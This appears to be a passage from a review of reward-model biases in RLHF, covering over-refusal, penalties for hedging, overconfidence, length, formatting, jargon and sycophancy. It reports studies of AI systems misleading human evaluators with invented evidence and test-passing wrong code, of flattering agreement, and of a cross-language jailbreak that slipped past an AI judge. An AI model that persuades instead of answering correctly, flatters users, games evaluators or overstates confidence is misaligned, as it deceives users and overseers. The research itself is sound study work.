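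*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broad shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its method adjusts a model's activations as it writes, and aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses needless refusals. On harmless prompts, it averages the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a judgment by GPT-5-mini on whether the response is a refusal. This suggests that the ordinary reward model is not enough by itself to discourage needless refusals.

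### Human and AI judges of refusals

These methods increasingly rely on language models to recognise a good refusal, so it matters how often people would agree with the models' judgments. Agreement is fairly high for narrow questions. Mu and colleagues checked their graders against 518 responses they had labelled by hand. A grader of about GPT-4's size was right 93.6% of the time on average, but a much smaller one was right only 43.8% of the time. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, GPT-5.5 reached moderate to high agreement with human labels on 100 refusals before it classified the full set of 3,200 responses.

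Judging whether a request should be refused is harder. When Mu and colleagues compared automatic labels with human labels for their training prompts, people agreed with 90% of the automatic labels for firm refusal and 85% of those for compliance. Where they disagreed, the policy would have learned to refuse requests that people considered harmless, or to comply with requests that people thought it should refuse.

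Automatic judges also disagree about what is unsafe. When three of them assessed the helpfulness-only assistant's responses to unsafe prompts from real conversations, they rated 69%, 74% and 86% of the responses safe. For the assistant trained on human labels, which refused far more, all three figures were about 99%. Judges thus agree when an assistant nearly always refuses but disagree about responses that partly comply, which safe completion encourages.

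A judge can also mistake the manner of a response for its substance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test that asked two models for tactics to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both refused when asked in English but answered when asked in Telugu, and one gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics at the end. The AI judge accepted this response because it discussed ethics. This is a single example, but the ethics section seems to have worked like the "correct code" comment that made judges more lenient towards wrong programs.

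## Direct answers, hedging and confident tone

People who ask a question usually want an answer, so it makes sense that they prefer responses that give one and that reward models learn this preference. If a user asks how many bones an adult human has, "206" is a better response than "I'm not sure" or a request for more context.

Responses that answer the question tend to sound more confident than responses that don't. A reward model may therefore learn to favour a confident tone, which becomes a problem when an assistant doesn't know the answer. If someone asks how many bones an adult human has, "212" sounds as sure as "206", and a reader who doesn't know the number can't tell from the tone that 212 is wrong.

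### Uncertainty in the votes

Holding length constant, Movva and colleagues found that responses in HH-RLHF have a win rate 7 percentage points higher when they give direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question, and 14 points lower when they express uncertainty or deflect instead of giving a direct, specific answer. For each feature, the two responses differ in about a quarter of pairs.

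The feature with the 14-point penalty covers both changing the subject, which is unhelpful, and admitting to not knowing, which may be the most honest response available. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes may learn to avoid any uncertainty. They note that this fits earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

The results for clarifying questions in the same dataset are less consistent. Asking for clarification when the question is unclear makes no difference to the win rate. The win rate is 6 points higher for responses with specific, usable details, which can include well-aimed clarifying questions, and 4 points higher for responses that avoid a generic "tell me more". Some of these small effects may be noise, but annotators seem to have objected more to vague questions than to questions in general.

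Other datasets also penalise responses that fail to commit, though not always.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
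| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses hedging and tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 |

PRISM's participants disliked both evasion and firm opinions. On controversial subjects, they wanted a substantive answer that didn't take sides. People can therefore prefer that a model answer the question without preferring that it sound sure. These figures don't cover confident answers that are plainly wrong, because the team had removed questions with objectively correct answers.

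### Why clarifying questions are hard to label

The value of a clarifying question depends on what the assistant writes after the user replies. Suppose a user asks who won the last World Cup, which could mean men's football, women's football, cricket or rugby. One response names the men's football champions and the other asks which tournament the user means. An annotator who sees only the conversation so far has to compare a complete answer with a question that doesn't yet give the user any information.

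Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this leads annotators to prefer complete answers that assume one meaning, and that assistants therefore rarely ask questions. They present this as speculation, and their experiment doesn't test it on human annotators.

The Bradley-Terry loss could discourage clarifying questions even if every annotator could foresee the rest of the conversation. Suppose 60% of users mean men's football, and each user votes for the response that serves them better. Those 60% choose the direct answer because it saves them a turn, and the other 40% choose the clarifying question because the direct answer is useless to them. The loss is then lowest when the direct answer scores 0.41 higher, even though answering directly gives 40% of users the wrong information and asking only requires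 a short reply from the rest. This happens because the votes don't record how much better one response is than the other for each user.

Zhang and colleagues instead label a response by where the conversation ends up. They take a question with several accepted answers and create one simulated user for each answer. A language model writes each user's reply to the clarifying question, and the assistant then gives its final answer. The score of the clarifying question is

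score = users who get the answer they expected / all simulated users.

A direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. When a user's question could refer to any of four tournaments, naming one champion scores at most 0.25, while a good clarifying question could score 1. This method gives rare meanings as much weight as common ones, so it probably favours clarifying questions more than real users would.

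They used these labels to train three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,960 questions that people had typed into Google. Of these questions, 1,172 were ambiguous. The table shows F1 scores, which here measure how well a system's answers match the ones its simulated users expected.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
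| Always asks, trained with a standard reward model's ranking of questions | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on how conversations ended | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on how conversations ended | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Labels based on later turns led to more useful questions than scores from the standard reward model, which was trained on about 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. But this reward model only ranked questions against each other, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have scored direct answers above questions. Part of the gain may also come from the known correct answers, which were used for the new labels but not given to the reward model.

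The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones, because they knew the answer they were looking for. Asking a clarifying question raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even when the original question was unambiguous. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies may still have given hints.

Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder than asking a good one. The Llama 2 system that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time. Its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate.

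### Scores for hedged answers

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF, the dataset in which uncertainty lost 14 points. The post uses sparse autoencoders trained on the model's activations to search for the features that change its score most. One of these features is active on the phrase "I don't know". In one pair, the response people had chosen contained the phrase, and switching the feature off raised that response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 1.23 turns an even chance of winning into a 77% chance.

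In a test where "I don't know" was the intended reply, the reward model scored it lower than "Paris is the capital of France." and even lower than a joke. Switching off the feature closed only part of the gap. The model also gave higher scores to responses that ended with punctuation, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

The labels show a much milder version of this preference. A reader of the post counted 165 training pairs in which "I don't know" appeared only in the preferred response and 230 in which it appeared only in the rejected one, so responses with the phrase won 42% of these pairs. A reward model that judged these responses by the phrase alone would minimise its loss by scoring those that contain it just 0.33 lower. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.23, because the feature may respond to more than the exact phrase and other features may offset it.

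That reward model was built on GPT-J, an old and fairly weak language model. Fein and colleagues tested hedging on the five reward models from their study of writing styles, and most of those models are far stronger. Their questions came from PlausibleQA, MMLU, BigBench and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, which cover factual knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. The reward models scored each answer in a direct form ("The answer is 206") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 206").

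The team argues that a reward model capable of judging the question should score the four kinds of answer in this order:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

The table averages each model's results over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Prefers a hedged wrong answer to a direct wrong one | Prefers a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
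|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |

On average, all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception on an individual question set was the AllenAI model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the model preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was right only about half the time even without hedging.

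A preference for direct answers would be less of a problem if it were limited to questions where the reward model ranked the answers correctly. The Skywork model built on Llama showed the preference even where its ranking was wrong. When it had ranked the direct answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged one 93–100% of the time, depending on the question set. When it had ranked them incorrectly, it still did so 87–100% of the time. The gap was much larger for the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when its ranking was correct and 23.5% when it was wrong.

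### Whether the proposed order is the right standard

The order suits questions with a settled answer, because a warning to check the answer makes a wrong answer less harmful and a correct one less useful. But the order alone doesn't determine when a policy should hedge, which also depends on the size of the gaps between ranks.

Suppose a policy has an answer that is right with probability p. Let C and W be the scores of a correct and a wrong answer stated directly, and Cₕ and Wₕ the scores of the same answers with a hedge. The policy's average scores are

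direct: pC + (1 − p)W

hedged: pCₕ + (1 − p)Wₕ.

If the scores follow the proposed order with no ties, hedging gives the higher average whenever p is below

p* = (Wₕ − W) / [(Wₕ − W) + (C − Cₕ)].

If hedging lowers a correct answer's score by 1 point and raises a wrong answer's score by 3, p* is 0.75, and the policy does best by hedging whenever its confidence is below 75%. If hedging raises a wrong answer's score by only 1 point, p* falls to 0.5. A developer who cared more about preventing confident mistakes would want a higher threshold, but any threshold between 0 and 1 is compatible with the order.

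The reward models in the experiment usually gave an answer a lower score when it was hedged, whether the answer was right or wrong. A policy trained to maximise such scores would have no reason to hedge, even if it were only 10% sure of its answer.

The proposed order also allows ties. A reward model whose scores did not depend on hedging would satisfy the order but give the policy no incentive to express doubt, so the order is only a minimum requirement.

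It is also less useful when the reward model can't judge the answer, and Fein and colleagues limit it to models that can. A model that can't judge the answer can't reliably rank correct answers first, but it could still encourage hedging. If it estimates a 50% chance that an answer is right, and the developer wants answers hedged below 75%, it should score the hedged version higher.

For some questions, such as whether it will rain next Saturday or whether a treatment will help a particular patient, the best answer is uncertain. "Probably" may be the most accurate answer anyone can give, and a flat "yes" would be worse even if it turned out to be right. On such questions, a well-placed hedge should raise the score of a good answer, which reverses the first two places in the order.

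### Stated confidence levels

An assistant can also express doubt as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took responses from the original RewardBench, added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and appended a random number to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then compared copies of the same response that differed only in this number.

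The reward model ArmoRM and a Tulu model trained with direct preference optimization, whose probabilities can serve as reward scores, both consistently preferred the copy with the higher number. This preference appeared for responses the benchmark labeled as rejected as well as for good ones, where it might be reasonable. When the team gave the chosen response a low number and the rejected one a high number, the rejected response won far more often than without the numbers.

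Fein and colleagues ran a similar test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They checked whether each reward model preferred higher stated confidence on questions where it could identify the correct answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork model built on Llama and lower for the other four, with DeBERTa at 0.00. Even in the better reward models, the preference for confidence is therefore only weakly related to whether that confidence is justified.

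Leng and colleagues asked policy models to rate their confidence in answers to common-sense questions. The models gave a wide range of ratings before RLHF or direct preference optimization, but mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale afterward.

The team reports that ordinary RLHF also made calibration worse, but the results are mixed. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For a Mistral model, the gap grew in most comparisons, by less than 0.02 each time. For a Llama model, it shrank in nine of twelve comparisons. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, the Llama model's gap fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The two changes are almost the same size, so the model probably kept stating nearly 100% confidence and was right more often.

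A variant of the training gives clearer evidence that the reward model's preference affects the policy. The team added the request for a confidence rating to some of the training prompts, so that the reward model scored the ratings along with the answers. They measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, where 0.5 means the ratings carry no information. When the Llama model answered directly, its AUC across six test sets fell from a range of 0.52 to 0.61 before RLHF to a range of 0.50 to 0.52 after this training.

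Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One trains the reward model further on copies of the same response with different numbers, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the response, obtains the score r for what is left, and sets

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

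where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it states 0.1. For a response 1 point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

When the Llama model answered the common-sense questions directly, its calibration error was 0.17 after ordinary RLHF, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Its AUC was 0.58, 0.56 and 0.58 respectively. On this test, the two remedies made the model's stated confidence more modest but did not help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

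Another weakness of the adjusted reward is that it treats an above-average score as a sign of a good answer. As an earlier section described, some prompts get higher scores than others even when people rate the responses about equally. On a prompt that tends to score high, the formula could reward confidence in a poor answer.

### Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

Reward models may favour a confident tone because the people who supply the labels do. Later researchers cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed responses when they sound assertive. If reward models learn this preference, a policy could raise its reward by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate.

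In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) claim to have observed this in practice. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time.

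In the programming task, the model wrote solutions to contest problems. There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it.

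The table shows the results for 250 questions per task. "Wrong outputs accepted" covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
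| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after RLHF in all three settings, but the share of correct outputs barely increased. Evaluators used the full three minutes per story both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The change was also widespread, with error rates rising for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the setting.

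After RLHF, the wrong answers were harder to recognise. The reading model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Now its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more believable. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

After RLHF, the programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, but only the later program passed the evaluator's checks. An earlier section raised this risk of training on judgments by people who can't easily check code.

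As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often, so the problem came from the imperfect reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the experiment

The paper presents its training as standard RLHF that produced misleading behaviour unintentionally. Three researchers who wanted to build on the work later examined its code and disputed this. In the reading task, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy. Using GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, the researchers found that most questions could not be answered from the part that remained. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

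The policy therefore had little chance of working out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, so training could improve little besides how persuasively the policy wrote. Even before RLHF, the model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, which suggests it was guessing. After the critics repeated the original RLHF procedure, their models gave the same letter for about 98% of questions.

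They then reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required a language model that could read longer texts, which they also prompted to reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward model's score, whereas it had fallen somewhat when they repeated the original setup.

To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and reasoning prompts but cut the stories again. Accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it no longer fell during training. The missing text explains a large part of the difference, but the new model or the prompts must explain some of the rest. They did not test the two separately.

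The original authors replied that popular reinforcement learning software commonly truncates text, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may face the same limits. They had withheld the story from the specialised reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long source. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that where to draw the line is debatable.

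The point about limited time is reasonable, since human labellers often can't verify what they read. But a hurried person who has the story can still look up a quotation, as the study's evaluators could, while a reward model without the story cannot. The paper also didn't mention the cuts, so readers couldn't know that the policy usually lacked the information it needed. The reading results are better evidence of what happens when neither the policy nor the reward model has the source than of what RLHF does by default.

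The critics did not rerun the programming task or the reading task with the specialised reward model. They found that the programming task's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect. That makes programming the stronger of the two results, though its reward came from two easy tests rather than a learned reward model. In the critics' rerun, the policy became more accurate when it could read the whole story, but because they did not repeat the human study, the rerun does not show whether its remaining wrong answers also became more convincing.

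## Length, formatting and agreement with the user

People have good reasons to like long answers, lists and agreement. A longer answer often contains more information, a list can be easier to follow than a paragraph, and a user who is right should be told so. A reward model trained on people's choices should therefore reward these features to some extent. It goes wrong if it rewards padding, bullet points that break up an argument, or agreement with a mistake just as much.

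Ordinary responses rarely show whether a reward model favors length itself or useful information, because the longer of two answers is often more informative. Early studies mostly measured how closely scores followed length. Later studies rewrote responses to change one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible.

### How much of the gain from RLHF came from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains human votes on long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from a technical question site and counts the one with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write good and bad responses.

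Responses became longer on all three datasets. To see what else had improved, the team sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward model's scores before and after RLHF within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length, and the rest came from the shift toward longer responses.

The team then repeated the training without a reward model. In its place they used a formula that depends only on length:

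reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The reward was highest when a response hit the target length, which was between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's models, compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after ordinary RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
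| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so training on length alone reproduced six of the eight percentage points gained on WebGPT and slightly more than the full gain on the other two datasets.

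One possible explanation, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulated annotators themselves favoured long responses. But that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, training on length produced responses that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight produced responses that averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The training also included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer but won only 53% and 51% of the time. The team suggests that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length by adding description.

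As far as this evaluation could measure, reward models fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons improved these policies about as much as an incentive to write more did, but the experiment doesn't show that the judges were only counting words.

### How a small imbalance becomes a strong reliance

In the labels, the longer response was chosen only slightly more often than the shorter one, in 55.7% of WebGPT's pairs, 59.6% of Stack's and 63.1% of RLCD's. Yet when Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Squaring the WebGPT correlation suggests that length accounted for roughly half of the variation in score between responses to the same prompt.

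Part of the growth comes from how developers use the score. A reward model that could detect only length would minimise its loss on WebGPT by scoring the longer response about 0.23 higher, which accurately predicts its 55.7% chance of being chosen. But best-of-n keeps the response with the highest score, however small its lead, so it would pick the longest response every time, even though voters chose the longer one only slightly more than half the time.

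The rest of the growth occurs because the reward model doesn't learn to judge accuracy and relevance well. If it did, they would account for most of the variation in its scores, and a small bonus for length would seldom change a ranking. On WebGPT, it matched only 61.5% of the labels, about six points more than always choosing the longer response would have.

The team followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data and found that the reward models had learned little from most of them, with the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses staying near zero. In the few pairs where a model scored one response much higher than the other, it usually favored the longer one, whether or not people had chosen it. A minority of easy pairs, in which people had chosen the longer response, seems to have shaped much of what the models learned.

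Balancing the data by length did not always help. The team discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often for any given difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On Stack, the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy was still 61.9%, so this reward model had learned something besides length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, perhaps because the good responses had other features that go with length, such as detail, which balancing would not remove.

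### Newer reward models can penalise length

Since 2023, developers have tried to remove the preference for length, for instance by curating training data or subtracting a penalty for long responses. Fein and colleagues tested whether the preference remained in the five reward models they had also tested for hedging. They used school mathematics problems, where short and long solutions can be equally correct.

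For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct solution and a wrong one, both averaging roughly 175 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long without changing the answer. The second and third columns of the table show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one. The last column shows the rank correlation between score and length across all responses in RewardBench 2.

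| Reward model | Correct solution at normal length | Correct solution, padded | Correlation with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

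DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when the two were about equally long. Its 83.7% in the next column reflects a preference for long text rather than mathematical skill. The four newer models judged the mathematics much better, but all did worse when the correct solution was padded. AllenAI's model lost 25 points and scored the wrong solution higher in almost 44% of cases.

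Penalizing padding is reasonable when a reward model compares two correct solutions, but preferring a wrong solution because it is shorter is harder to defend. Some of the fall may instead come from mistakes introduced by the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the long versions.

The last column shows that the newer models' scores still rise with length on RewardBench 2. This can be consistent with the test result because the correlation pools responses to very different prompts. Some prompts call for long answers and some receive higher scores in general, so length and score can rise together even if a reward model doesn't favor length. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each of 512 general prompts, the correlation with length averaged 0.10 in absolute value over the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72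 with a similar measure. The prompts and policies differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the general preference for length has become much weaker since 2023. The remaining preference depends on the model and the task, and can favor either longer or shorter responses.

### Simple text measures as rewards

Simple measures other than length can also partly replace a reward model. *BLEUBERI* (2025) uses BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the words and short phrases a response shares with a reference answer. On general instruction datasets, BLEU agreed with human preferences about as well as strong reward models did. On four benchmarks, policies trained to maximise BLEU were competitive with policies trained against a reward model. Human evaluators rated the outputs of both about equally good.

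This is surprising, because Gehrmann recounts that earlier generators trained on word overlap had learned to write broken prose. The later work started from much stronger language models and had good reference answers. Because a person or a stronger model has already answered the question correctly in the reference, a BLEU score partly reflects content. Padding doesn't help, because extra words that don't appear in the reference lower the score. A standard reward model has to judge content without a reference.

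*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains models on mathematics without using any correct answers. A response earns a reward of 1 if it follows the conventions of a written solution and 0 otherwise, and this is combined with a second reward based on its length. The paper argues that both features correlate closely with correctness in mathematics. That may be true at the start of training, but once the features earn rewards, a model can produce them without solving the problem, so the correlation is likely to weaken.

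### Adding one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features of responses: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of a response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the plain version might mention healthy blood pressure, while the version with jargon mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis".

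The team collected 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Testing for sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so a language model wrote questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, the team used questions about language research, where a good answer should be specific.

GPT-4o first answered each question. It then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. The experiment compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original answer, because rewriting also changes small things such as word choice. Those changes should largely cancel out when both versions have been rewritten.

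Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the features. Judging vagueness required technical knowledge, so three of the paper's authors did it.

Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset, scored the same pairs. The general-purpose language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also compared the versions as AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an overall disagreement rate with the human majority of 39.4%, which is also the average for the reward models alone.

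The average hides large differences between the features:

- **Length.** Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did so in 33.7%.
- **Jargon.** Reward models preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The models and the human majority disagreed on more than half of the pairs.
- **Vagueness.** Reward models preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. Disagreement was again above half.
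- **Sycophancy.** People preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, and reward models slightly less often. AI judges preferred it in roughly 75–85% of pairs.
- **Structure.** Reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. They disagreed on only about 13% of pairs.

The reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, choosing the technical version 47.5% of the time, whereas people clearly preferred plain words and chose the technical version only 20.9% of the time. The models were also poor at predicting which uses of jargon people would accept. They agreed with people no more often than if the two sets of choices had been independent, which would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs.

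The same calculation makes the agreement on structure less impressive. If reward models and people each independently chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs, compared with the 13% observed. Most of the agreement comes from a shared general preference for structure. The experiment offers much weaker evidence that reward models can identify when prose would have been better.

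Some of the disagreement must also come from noise in the human votes. The paper measures agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Average agreement for length was 71.9%, so only about one pair in six was unanimous. With so many split votes, three other judges might well have produced a different majority, and no model could have matched both. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges were authors who knew the study's purpose.

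### From the training data to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

Over the five features, the correlation with people's choices between the rewritten versions averaged −0.12, so people mildly disliked the features overall. The correlation with a reward model's choices averaged +0.36, so it relied on the features more strongly than people did, and in the opposite direction.

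Jargon shows how this can happen. In ordinary responses, technical terms often come from a writer who knows the subject, so a response with jargon may win because it is more accurate. The 54.4% in the training data would then reflect expertise as well as vocabulary. The rewritten pairs separate the two, and they show that people dislike the vocabulary by itself. A reward model trained only on responses where jargon and expertise occur together can learn to reward jargon even when the expertise is missing.

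The correlations exaggerate the contrast in one respect, because they record which version got the higher score but not by how much. A reward model that scored the longer version just 0.1 higher in every pair would count as preferring length 100% of the time, even though the Bradley-Terry formula would give the longer version only a 52% chance of winning. Whether such a small gap matters depends on how hard a developer optimises against the score. The team also retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs to reduce the disagreement, which a later section covers.

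### A few hundred pairs can instil a taste for formatting

The imbalances described so far were spread across whole datasets. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked how little biased data it takes to give a reward model a preference for formatting.

"From Lists to Emojis: How Format Bias Affects Model Alignment" tested existing models by comparing responses that had a feature such as bold type with copies that had the same words but lacked the feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward model ArmoRM did so in 98%. A model's preference for one kind of formatting did little to predict its preference for others. ArmoRM was neutral on lists, preferring them in 50.5% of pairs, compared with about 76% for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also preferred emojis in 87% of pairs, while another Llama-based reward model preferred them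 in only 15%.

For the main experiment, the researchers started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every example containing bold type or lists. They then added a small number of new pairs in which both responses had the same content but only the chosen one used bold type or lists. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each mixture, and the table shows how often each model preferred formatted text.

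| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Adding about 100 pairs was enough to make a reward model with no preference about lists clearly favor them. So few were enough because the two responses in each added pair differ only in formatting. The model can lower its loss on these pairs only by scoring formatting higher, so every pair pushes the score in the same direction.

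The team had removed all the other examples with lists or bold type, so nothing else in the data counteracted the 500 biased pairs. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of pairs contain formatting in both chosen and rejected responses, and 500 biased pairs would probably have less effect. The experiment is a good model of a feature that is rare in the training data, where a handful of unrepresentative pairs could determine how the reward model scores it.

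Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with the biased reward models. The starting model already used bold type and lists often, and this training made it use them more. Adding a list is easier than improving an argument, so a policy will tend to learn to raise its reward through formatting first.

### Agreement in the votes

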